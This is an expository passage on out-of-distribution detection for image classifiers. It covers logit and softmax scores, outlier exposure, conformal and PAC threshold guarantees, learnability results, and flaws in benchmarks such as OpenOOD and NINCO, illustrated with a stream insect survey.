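Scores based on a classifier's outputs depend on the same features, so they also fail when the features of dogs and cats overlap. The classifier can also assign low confidence to an in-distribution image or high confidence to an OOD one.

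Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several labelled objects. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out nominal pictures with more than one correct label. The classifiers were rightly much less certain about these than about other nominal pictures, but this uncertainty was hard to distinguish from their uncertainty on OOD images. The AUROC for these pictures against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. A larva in the insect survey that could be either *Calineuria* or *Doroneuria* causes the same problem.

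The opposite error is easy to produce. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and gave it pictures of dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it did real trucks. The pictures were clear, so poor image quality or wrong labels cannot explain the result. Networks trained on ImageNet had similar trouble with pictures of stripes, on which every output score performed at about chance.

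Li and colleagues measured how common such errors are in 14 networks trained or pretrained in different ways, using the same three OOD sets. With each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar pictures, softmax confidence missed an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones (a measure called FPR95), and maximum logit, entropy and energy each missed over 60% on average.

Combining the two kinds of evidence sometimes helps. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. The sum improved texture detection for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the simpler scores either.

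### Training on outliers

Garrepalli's random forest did well because it had seen aliens. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, gives the network something similar during training. It adds a set of outside images, called outliers, and trains the classifier to be undecided about them. In Li and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the quantity to minimise is

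E[CE(*f*(*x*), *y*)] + α E[CE(*f*(*x*′), *u*)].

The first term is the ordinary training loss on nominal images *x* with labels *y*. In the second, *x*′ is an outlier, *u* gives every known class the same probability, and α sets the weight of this term. CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the network's probabilities match the target.

For an outlier, the cross-entropy is −(1/*K*) Σₖ log *p*ₖ. The leaf to which the three-species classifier gave probabilities of 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045 has a cross-entropy of 2.09, while three equal probabilities would give the minimum, 1.10. Training to reduce this cross-entropy on leaves therefore lowers the classifier's confidence on them. The hope is that it will also lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs that were not among the training outliers.

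Garrepalli says that outlier exposure performs well, but he did not use it because no suitable outliers were available for his problem. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, using small photographs of other objects as the outliers. It detected most of six OOD collections better than an ordinary classifier did. The exception was handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs, so the network had apparently learned little about them from the outliers.

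Outlier exposure also made the classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues tested it under covariate shift, using pictures of the same categories from two other collections and CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and similar changes. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on these tests, and it also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. This is probably because a network trained to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of unusual pictures also gives them on unusual pictures of known objects. For the stream survey, better rejection of stones might mean more mistakes whenever someone changes the lamp.

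The evidence comes from one type of network and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ in other cases. Lower accuracy under a new lamp matters less if an expert will check everything unusual than if the system has to keep working without help.

### Synthetic outliers and an "other" class

When no outside images are available, researchers can make some. Garrepalli describes a method by Neal and colleagues (2018) that trains a classifier to reject synthetic images. The images come from a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. Vyas and colleagues train several networks, each with a different known class left out, and use the missing class as that network's outliers.

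Dietterich and Guyer discuss a third method, Adversarial Reciprocal Points, which generates outliers near the centre of the feature space and trains the network to separate them from the known classes. In their view, this still improves detection of missing familiarity, because it moves the known classes farther from the region where novel objects tend to fall.

An alternative is to add an "other" class for everything else. Li and colleagues call this the most natural solution, because the network then has a correct answer for an unfamiliar input. They tested it by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network assigned bottles and cans to "other", since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

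The test uses only two categories, which are a poor sample of everything that isn't a keyboard or a porcupine. A larger sample would cover more cases, but the test would still be difficult for any object that resembles a known class more closely than it resembles the examples of "other". Rashid and colleagues' PreLoad is guaranteed to assign inputs extremely far from the training data to its extra class, but that guarantee doesn't cover a mouse, which is too similar to a porcupine.

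The extra classes in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment avoid part of this problem. Their network had to learn what distinguishes each of the 80 classes, whereas a single "other" class or outlier exposure only requires features that separate the outside images from the known ones. Some of the additional features may also be useful for a new category. But someone has to label the extra images, while outlier exposure can use unlabelled ones.

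### Better classifiers and wider training

Training a better classifier may help even without outside images. According to Dietterich and Guyer, Vaze and colleagues found that a well-trained classifier's maximum logit could match specialised methods such as the Mahalanobis distance. One of their networks, trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, classified 94.6% of known images correctly and reached an AUROC of 0.877 on the novel ones. Garrepalli's networks had about 86% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.776. The networks differed in design and training, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself, but Garrepalli also reports that better classifiers produced better features for detection.

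The familiarity hypothesis could explain why better classifiers tend to be better at detecting unknown categories. A classifier that reliably finds the features of known objects gives those objects consistently high logits, so an image without those features stands out more clearly. A poor classifier gives low logits to many known objects too, and Garrepalli notes that detectors struggle to tell misclassified images of known objects from images of unknown ones.

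Li and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with 54 ImageNet models of nine designs. Softmax confidence tended to detect OOD images better in the more accurate models. On ImageNet-OOD, the relationship was nearly linear up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, models with similar accuracy could differ considerably in how well they detected OOD images, and the data used for pretraining (general training before training on the task) mattered more.

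Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many categories to anyone who still wants to build a detector from a classifier. A network that has already learned to separate dogs from cats will not confuse their features just because its current task covers only cats, aeroplanes and trucks. The improvement with scale can be large. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 with the maximum logit was 85% for a small network trained only on ImageNet and 45% for the largest network they tested, a transformer called DINOv2 ViT-G/14 pretrained on internet-scale data.

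That still leaves almost half of the OOD images undetected. Even when trained on labelled in-distribution and OOD images, a linear classifier on the largest network's features scored more than five percentage points below a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical score was lower still, and much of the gap again came from irrelevant feature directions. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the missing distinctions very slowly, and that increasing scale does not change what the scores measure.

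Some of the best results also have a simpler explanation. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. These models had probably seen the "unknown" categories during pretraining, and perhaps the same images. Such pretraining is useful to someone who needs to reject those categories, but the higher scores are little evidence that the models would detect a species that no collection contains.

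### How far the objection goes

Li and colleagues call the whole approach misspecified, but their experiments show only that distance and uncertainty are imperfect substitutes for the probability that an input is OOD, not that they are useless. The maximum logit reached an AUROC above 0.88 on Dietterich and Guyer's held-out CIFAR-10 classes, where most novel objects lacked enough of the familiar features. How well a substitute works depends on how often unfamiliar inputs share the features of known ones.

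Li and colleagues ask for methods that estimate the probability directly, but Zhang and colleagues' proof means that those methods would also need assumptions about the OOD inputs. Li and colleagues argue more convincingly that users of existing detectors make such assumptions without stating them. Anyone who uses a detector based on the maximum logit, for instance, assumes that unfamiliar objects will lack familiar features.

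*Decodable but Not Detectable* (July 2026), a response to Li and colleagues, accepts their argument and describes a separate cause of poor results. One benchmark included a class from the training data among its supposedly OOD images. It therefore penalised detectors that correctly treated those images as familiar. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so that failure came from how the test was built. The paper also reports a large gap between detectors with and without labelled OOD examples.

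## Where should the alarm threshold be set, and can a detection rate be guaranteed?

Someone with only nominal data can measure a threshold's false alarm rate but not its missed alarm rate. To measure the false alarm rate, they can score nominal inputs that the detector hasn't trained on and count how many exceed the threshold. The missed alarm rate depends on how anomalies score, which can't be measured from nominal data.

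Suppose a detector's scores for larvae of the species it was trained on follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of these larvae. If the scores for larvae of new species have the same spread and a mean of 4, the threshold misses about 1% of them. If the mean is 1, it misses 74%, and if the mean is 0, it misses 95%. The data from the trained species are the same in all three cases, so they can't determine how many larvae of new species the threshold will miss.

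### Guaranteeing the false alarm rate

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to control false alarms that works with any detector. The user sets aside *n* nominal examples, called the calibration set, and trains the detector on the others. The p-value of a new input *x* is then

*u*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least *A*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1).

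With 99 calibration larvae, a new specimen that outscores all but two of them has a p-value of 3/100, or 0.03. If the user flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less, the false alarm rate is at most 5%. This is because a new nominal larva comes from the same process as the calibration larvae, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all are ranked by score. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top five.

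The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the data or the quality of the detector. Even a detector that assigns scores at random meets it, but that detector also flags only 5% of the aliens. The guarantee requires future nominal inputs to come from the same process as the calibration set, so it no longer holds if someone changes the lamp. With *n* calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a user who has 99 examples and wants a false alarm rate below 1% can't flag anything.

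The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the user might have collected. For any one set, the actual false alarm rate can be higher or lower. When the scores are continuous, it follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (*n* + 1) times the nominal rate, rounded down. If a user aims for 10% with 100 calibration examples, there is about a 5.5% chance that the actual rate exceeds 15%. With 1,600 examples, the chance that it exceeds 12% is only about 0.5%. A user who wants a lower rate needs more data. With a 1% target and 1,600 examples, there is still about a 3% chance that the actual rate exceeds 1.5%.

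Bates and colleagues therefore propose adjusted p-values that are valid at every cut-off at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment makes the p-values larger: in their example with a calibration set of 1,000, 0.025 rises to about 0.038 and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. An input has to look more unusual before the detector flags it, so the detector misses more aliens.

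Sharing one calibration set among many inputs also makes their p-values dependent, because an unlucky calibration set shifts them all together. This is a problem for Fisher's method, a standard test that combines many p-values and assumes they are independent. A biologist might use it to check whether a net contains any aliens at all. Bates and colleagues show that when the calibration set is large and the batch of inputs is three times its size, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so about 20% of the time. They also derive a correction.

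### Recovering the aliens' scores from a mixed sample

Controlling missed alarms requires some evidence about aliens. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) get it from an unlabelled sample, which in the insect survey could be the unsorted contents of many nets. Nobody has to identify the specimens, but the user must know the fraction α that are aliens. The method also uses a clean sample, which contains only species the classifier was trained on.

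Let *F*₀(τ), *F*ₐ(τ) and *F*ₘ(τ) be the shares of nominal inputs, aliens and mixed inputs that score at or below τ. The mixture consists of 1 − α nominal inputs and α aliens, so

*F*ₘ(τ) = (1 − α) *F*₀(τ) + α *F*ₐ(τ).

The user can estimate *F*₀ from the clean sample and *F*ₘ from the mixed one. Solving for the remaining term gives

*F*ₐ(τ) = [*F*ₘ(τ) − (1 − α) *F*₀(τ)] / α.

This is the missed alarm rate at threshold τ. The method uses the highest threshold that keeps this rate at or below a chosen limit *q*, because a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms.

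Here is an invented example in which 20% of the mixed sample are aliens.

| Threshold | Clean sample at or below it | Mixed sample at or below it | Missed alarm rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 65% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 74% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 81.8% | 25% | 4% |

At a threshold of 0.4, for example, the missed alarm rate is (0.65 − 0.8 × 0.80)/0.2 = 0.05. A biologist who wants to catch 95% of the aliens should therefore use 0.4, although the detector will also flag a fifth of the specimens from trained species. A better detector would raise fewer false alarms at the same detection rate. A poor one can still reach the required rate, but only by flagging most of the nominal inputs.

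### How much data the guarantee needs

The estimate of *F*ₐ is sensitive to sampling error, because the calculation divides a small difference by α. If 66% of the mixed sample happened to fall below 0.4 instead of 65%, the calculated missed alarm rate would be 10% instead of 5%. With a smaller α, the same one-point error would change the rate by more.

Liu and colleagues prove how much data is enough. Suppose both samples contain *n* inputs and

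*n* > ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)².

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold detects at least a fraction 1 − (*q* + ε) of future aliens, where ε allows for sampling error. The proof has three steps.

1. An error of at most *e* in each of the two estimated curves causes an error of at most *e*(2 − α)/α in *F*ₐ. To keep this below ε, both curves must be accurate to within αε/(2 − α).
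2. A 1990 theorem by Massart bounds the chance that a curve estimated from *n* independent examples is off by more than *e* anywhere. The chance is at most 2 exp(−2*ne*²).
3. Both curves are accurate with probability 1 − δ if each is accurate with probability √(1 − δ). Setting Massart's bound equal to 1 − √(1 − δ) and solving for *n* gives the formula.

For a slack of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the product of the first two factors is about 874. If aliens make up half of the mixture, the last factor is 3² = 9, so each sample needs about 7,900 inputs. If they make up a tenth, the last factor is 19² = 361, and each sample needs about 315,000. At 1%, each sample needs about 35 million.

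These sample sizes guarantee 90% detection when *q* is 0.05, because the slack ε adds to the share of missed alarms. To guarantee 95%, the user could set both *q* and ε to 0.025, which quadruples each sample to about 1.26 million inputs at α = 0.1.

In the later, longer version of their paper, Liu and colleagues also calculate how to divide a fixed number of examples between the two samples. An almost even split is best when aliens are rare. When aliens make up 90% of the mixture, roughly four fifths of the examples should go to the mixed sample, which is then nearly a direct sample of aliens.

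The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The user knows α.
- Both samples consist of independent draws, and the nominal part of the mixture comes from the same process as the clean sample.
- Future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share of the inputs may change.
- The scores have continuous distributions, so ties don't occur.

The assumption about the nominal part of the mixture is easy to violate. A curated training set may contain equal numbers of every species, while a net catches mostly common ones. The subtraction would then attribute some of the difference between common and rare species to aliens.

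### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with nine variables, using an isolation forest as the detector. For each alien, they drew three or four of the variables from distributions with a higher mean than in nominal data. They aimed to detect 95% of aliens. The method often missed this target when samples were small and aliens were rare, which is unsurprising because 100 inputs with α = 0.01 contain about one alien. With more data and a larger α, it generally reached the target. The sample sizes required by the theorem were larger than necessary, especially for small samples.

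They then used six collections from the UCI repository, a public archive of data sets, and treated some classes in each as aliens. In the 2022 results, false alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%, depending on the collection and on α. In the 2018 version, which used different sample sizes, they ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. The detection rate was close to 95% on the two largest collections, Shuttle and Covertype.

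False alarm rates were at least 30% on both image collections tested. On one of them, Tiny ImageNet, the classifier was trained on 200 classes, 800 others were treated as aliens, and softmax confidence was the score. The detection rate was again close to 95%, so the thresholds were well chosen. The false alarms occurred because the score separated known classes from aliens badly, which no threshold can correct.

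### When nobody knows the fraction of aliens

A user who isn't sure of α can use an upper bound α′ instead. Liu and colleagues prove that the detection guarantee still holds if the detector is "admissible", which means that at every threshold it flags at least as large a share of the mixture as of the clean sample. Overestimating α is safe but increases false alarms. In the invented example, the missed alarm rate at the threshold of 0.4 is 5%, but a user who assumes that α is 25% instead of 20% would calculate a rate of 20% and lower the threshold unnecessarily.

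Overestimating α even slightly can greatly increase false alarms. When Liu and colleagues added between 0.2 and 1 percentage points to the true α on the UCI collections, the detection rate rose by 0.1 to 4.7 points, but the false alarm rate rose by up to 24.6 points.

Underestimating α is more dangerous, because the guarantee no longer holds. If the user in the example assumes 15%, the calculated missed alarm rate at a threshold of 0.6 is about 1%, but the true rate is 25%. In this case the user could notice the error, because the same calculation at a threshold of 0.5 gives −17%, and a share of aliens can't be negative.

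Several methods for estimating α use this sign. They look for the smallest α that gives a valid distribution of alien scores. But the true value can be larger, and the two samples can't rule that out. Suppose 20% of a mixed sample are aliens and half of those aliens get exactly the same distribution of scores as trained species. The sample then has the same distribution of scores as one in which only 10% are aliens and all of them look unusual. Mathematically, any α′ above the true α also fits, with the alien distribution

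*F*′ₐ = [(α′ − α) *F*₀ + α *F*ₐ] / α′.

An estimator that targets the smallest value would return 10% in this example. The user would then set a threshold that catches 95% of the unusual aliens but flags the others only as often as it flags trained species. With a 5% false alarm rate, the true detection rate would be 50%. The estimate leaves out the unknown species that look most like known ones. These are also the hardest to handle in the survey.

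Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that, under a mild condition on the nominal data, no method can give a useful upper bound on even the smallest valid α without further assumptions, however much data it has. Liu's group still tested nine estimators of α and used five of them to set thresholds on the UCI collections. With enough data, most gave reasonable thresholds, but one consistently overestimated α and caused many false alarms. Their own estimator was among the best but seriously underestimated α on Covertype when it used isolation forest scores. These estimates are useful in practice but don't come with the theorem's guarantee.

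An expert can supply the missing information by identifying the specimens in a random subset of the mixed sample. If 30 of 300 are aliens, a standard calculation gives an upper bound on α of about 13% with 95% confidence. This bound is valid even if the aliens look like known species. But it is three points above the estimate of 10%, and in the UCI tests an excess of one point or less added many false alarms.

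### When the aliens change

The method averages over all the aliens in the mixed sample, so the guarantee applies only while the mix of different kinds of aliens stays the same. Suppose 90% of the aliens in the sample are leaves and stones, of which the detector misses 2%, and 10% are unknown stoneflies, of which it misses 32%. The overall missed alarm rate is 5%. If stoneflies make up half the aliens the next year, the rate rises to 17% at the same threshold. New classes turned up within a year in the Finnish lake programme, which suggests that such changes are common.

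The assumption fails completely when an opponent chooses inputs to evade the detector, because there is no fixed distribution of aliens to estimate and the opponent can keep submitting whatever scores below the threshold. Liu and colleagues consider their assumption appropriate for the insect survey but say that adversarial settings need a different kind of guarantee.

### What can a detector learn from nominal data alone?

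Many users have no mixed sample. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when an algorithm can succeed with only labelled nominal data. They consider a set of possible situations, each with a nominal distribution, an OOD distribution and a share π of OOD inputs. They call OOD detection learnable for that set if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation as the training data grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on the situation.

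They first show that overlap between the nominal and OOD distributions can make this impossible. Suppose nominal values are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD values between 1 and 3. Values between 1 and 2 could come from either. The best rule accepts these values if OOD inputs are rarer than nominal ones and rejects them if OOD inputs are more common. The training data contain no information about π, so an algorithm can't determine which rule to use.

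Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy:

min *R* = (1 − π) min *R*_in + π min *R*_out, for every π.

Here *R*_in is the error on nominal inputs, *R*_out the error on OOD inputs, and *R* the error on the mixture. Each minimum is the lowest error that any available classifier can reach. In the example, accepting everything makes *R*_in zero and rejecting everything makes *R*_out zero, so the right side is always zero. But when π is one half, even the best single rule is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, so the condition fails and the problem isn't learnable.

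The result depends partly on the share π being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that some problems with overlap become learnable if the algorithm knows π in advance. It then only has to match the best rule for that share, and even that rule makes errors. Overlap can also prevent learning when performance is measured by AUROC, which needs no threshold, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

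Learning to detect OOD inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with nominal ones. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps between them. If nominal and OOD inputs can occupy any two separate sets of values, a new value in a gap could be an OOD input or a nominal input of a kind not yet seen. Fang and colleagues proved that learning is impossible in this case for many common types of classifier. Garov and Chaudhuri extended this to all classifiers, and showed that it holds even if the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from one situation to another.

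Learning is possible if OOD inputs always stay at least a known distance from nominal ones. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a procedure that rejects any input that could be OOD given the training data. If the minimum distance is 0.2 and the training values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the procedure accepts everything from −0.1 to 1.1, because each point in that range is within 0.2 of a training value, and rejects the rest. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold set to the known distance. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the nominal region. If that region has a limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough for any nominal distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that learning is also possible for separate distributions when one of the two has a sufficiently smooth density.

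Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable for separate distributions when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital photographs meet the first condition because each pixel value has a limited number of levels. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images, and learnability describes only what happens as the training data grow without limit.

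Fang and colleagues conclude that far OOD inputs are learnable with a suitable classifier, that near ones may not be, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Known and unknown classes overlap when, for example, an unknown stonefly species can produce the same image as one in the training set. Liu and colleagues can still guarantee that a detector catches most such stoneflies, because their method uses a mixed sample of known and unknown species and sets no limit on false alarms.

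Detectors often do better in tests than the impossibility theorems might lead one to expect. The theorems concern the worst case in a large set of possible situations, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have more favourable properties. A good test result is therefore compatible with the theorems, but it doesn't guarantee how well the detector will do on other kinds of OOD inputs.

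### When aliens are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an alien, and the detector catches 95% of aliens with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 aliens and 4,995 of the 99,900 nominal inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs, or 1.9%, are aliens.

In general, with detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

α*d* / [α*d* + (1 − α)*f*].

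| Share of inputs that are aliens | Share of alarms that are real | Alarms to check per alien found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 16% | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 54 |

If a taxonomist needs five minutes per specimen, the 54 checks needed to find each alien take about four and a half hours. That would be too long for a routine survey but perhaps acceptable for detecting an invasive species early. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%.

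A user who processes inputs in batches can limit the share of false alarms directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this in three steps:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the *m* inputs and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *r* for which the *r*th p-value is at most *rt*/*m*, where *t* is the largest acceptable share of false alarms.
3. Flag the *r* inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no *r* qualifies.

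Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values even though they aren't independent. The expected share of alarms that are false is at most *t*, again on average over calibration sets. If a batch has no alarms, the share counts as zero.

The procedure can therefore meet its target by flagging nothing. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains one alien and the user accepts 10% false alarms. The procedure can flag the alien alone only if its p-value is at most 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001. A p-value that low requires at least 9,999 calibration examples, and with exactly 9,999, the alien must score higher than all of them.

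The detection guarantee is also almost unattainable with an ordinary mixed sample when aliens are rare. With one alien per 1,000 inputs, a slack of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 3.5 billion inputs in each sample. Liu and colleagues suggest using a mixed sample with a higher share of aliens where possible, since the resulting threshold remains valid when aliens are rarer in use. Biologists could collect the sample from streams with many species missing from the training data, but only if those species are representative of the aliens the detector will encounter later.

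## How well do detectors perform in tests, and what do the tests hide?

In tests on photographs, the better detectors separate nominal images from obviously different ones, such as textures, with an AUROC above 0.9. On images of similar objects that are not in the classifier's list of classes, standard ImageNet classifiers mostly score below 0.8, and newer methods often barely improve on softmax confidence. These scores depend heavily on which OOD images researchers choose, and several popular collections of these images are faulty.

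### How OpenOOD compares detectors

For years, researchers each picked their own test images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) complained in *OpenOOD* that some reported only the datasets on which their method did well. Others competed over scores already above 99%. *OpenOOD* therefore put 35 methods into one program with nine standard tests, four of them for OOD detection. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended it to 40 methods and larger image collections in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

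With CIFAR-10 as the nominal data, a test in version 1.5 has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.
2. Choose the detector's settings using 1,000 other CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 OOD images, from 20 categories that do not appear in the test.
3. Compute anomaly scores for the remaining 9,000 CIFAR-10 images and for six collections of OOD images.
4. Calculate the AUROC for each collection, and average the results separately for near and far OOD.

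The near collections are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other objects and animals. The far ones contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the near collections are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far ones are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods described earlier. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three training runs of a small network, ResNet-18, and the ImageNet figures come from one ResNet-50.

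| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
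| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

On ImageNet, ASH beats softmax confidence by more than ten points on far OOD but by only two on near OOD. The gap between near and far is partly due to how they were defined. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which images are close in meaning when there are 1,000 varied categories, so they sorted the ImageNet collections into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors.

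The best near-OOD result on ImageNet in version 1.5 was 0.822. It came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the classifier on blends of each picture and altered copies of it. The same combination scored 0.961 on far OOD. The more recent results described earlier can't be ranked against these scores because they come from different networks and collections. Pasarkar and Dieng's AUROC of 0.885 (2026) is an average over three ImageNet networks, and Li and colleagues' FPR95 of 45% (2025) is for DINOv2 ViT-G/14 on ImageNet-OOD.

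### Detecting OOD images with words

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on pictures paired with captions. One network turns a picture into a vector *h*, another turns a text into a vector *t*, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with those of short descriptions of each category, such as "a photo of a stonefly", and chooses the category with the closest match. Users can therefore write a new list of categories without training a new classifier.

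The simplest detector built on CLIP, maximum concept matching, is softmax confidence with similarities in place of logits. It measures the cosine similarity between the picture and each category's description, divides the results by a temperature *T* and applies softmax. Suppose a picture of a larva has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three stonefly names, and a picture of a leaf has 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17. If *T* is 0.05, the largest probability is 0.79 for the larva and 0.38 for the leaf.

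Softmax still compares only the listed categories with one another, so an unfamiliar picture that is much closer to one name than to the others will look familiar. A second approach adds labels unrelated to the task and measures their share of the probability. Suppose the extra labels are "leaf" and "pebble". Similarities of 0.28 and 0.15 to the leaf picture would give them a combined share of 75%, while similarities of 0.17 and 0.15 to the larva picture would give them only 9%.

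The extra labels work like outlier exposure, but with words instead of pictures, and they have the same weakness. They help only if one of them describes the unfamiliar input better than the known names do. Nobody can write a specific label for an undescribed stonefly species, and a general label such as "insect larva" would fit the trained species just as well.

Tests of the simpler method gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP was substantially better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design on far OOD, but the comparison on near OOD was inconclusive. *In or Out?*, by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, reports an average FPR95 on NINCO of 67% for a large CLIP model and 80% for a smaller one, compared with 27.5% for the best ImageNet classifier. CLIP may do better with detectors designed for it, since most existing detectors need a conventional classifier.

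### What "unseen" means after training on web data

A category missing from a classifier's list may still have appeared in the network's training data. Pictures and captions from the web probably include most of the objects in these tests, along with their names, so a high score from a model trained on them is weak evidence that it would detect a species nobody has photographed.

The evidence on how much earlier exposure helps is mixed. In Li and colleagues' tests, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored much higher on ImageNet-OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested networks on NINCO, most of whose pictures come from other sources, and found that pretraining helped about as much on categories that overlap with ImageNet-21K as on those that don't.

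A network can also learn a distinction that its detector does not use. The Galápagos fur seal is one of NINCO's hardest categories, because ImageNet's list contains sea lions but no fur seals. The best detector in *In or Out?*, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepted 98% of the fur seal pictures as nominal. Yet a transformer trained to name the ImageNet-21K categories classified 92% of the same pictures as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions.

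### Nominal objects in the OOD collections

Tests count every accepted OOD image as a missed detection, which is unfair if the image contains an object from one of the classifier's classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the main OOD datasets used with ImageNet for such objects, leaving out unclear cases.

| Collection | Share of pictures showing an ImageNet category |
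|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some categories overlap by definition. Places includes hayfields, for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet category. Other pictures happen to contain a known object, such as a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

These errors penalise good classifiers most. One picture shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a category for oranges but not for flying foxes. A strong transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the test recorded a failure to detect an OOD image. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted that as a correct detection.

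When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the nominal pictures from their sample of Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by about 26 percentage points with softmax confidence and 33 with the Mahalanobis distance. The faulty pictures had therefore also made the difference between the two methods look smaller than it was.

The problem also affects OpenOOD's results, because SSB-hard is one of its two near collections for ImageNet. A perfect detector would give a low anomaly score to every picture that contains a known object, so the mislabelled pictures would score no higher than nominal ones, and its AUROC on SSB-hard would be about 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79. Even with a perfect result on NINCO, the other near collection, its near-OOD average would be only about 0.90. A score of 0.822 is therefore closer to the maximum than it looks, though the exact limit may differ because OpenOOD uses 980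 of SSB-hard's 1,000 categories.

### NINCO and the blank images

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid these errors. They inspected every picture themselves and removed any that was doubtful or showed even part of a known object. NINCO has 5,879 pictures in 64 categories, more than half of which came from the Species collection. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a reliable benchmark for ImageNet.

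The figures below are FPR95, averaged over the 64 categories, so lower is better.

| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K? | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384 (transformer) | yes | 51.9% | 27.5% | 32.6% |
| ViT-B-384 (transformer) | no | 69.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | yes | 47.2% | 49.6% | 41.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | no | 64.7% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
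| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | no | 72.4% | 85.9% | 78.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance gives both the best and the worst result in the table, so a score can't be judged without considering the network it is used with. Its 27.5% is an average over categories with very different results. Besides the fur seals, the detector accepted 91% of the cat-faced spiders, which it confused with barn spiders, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

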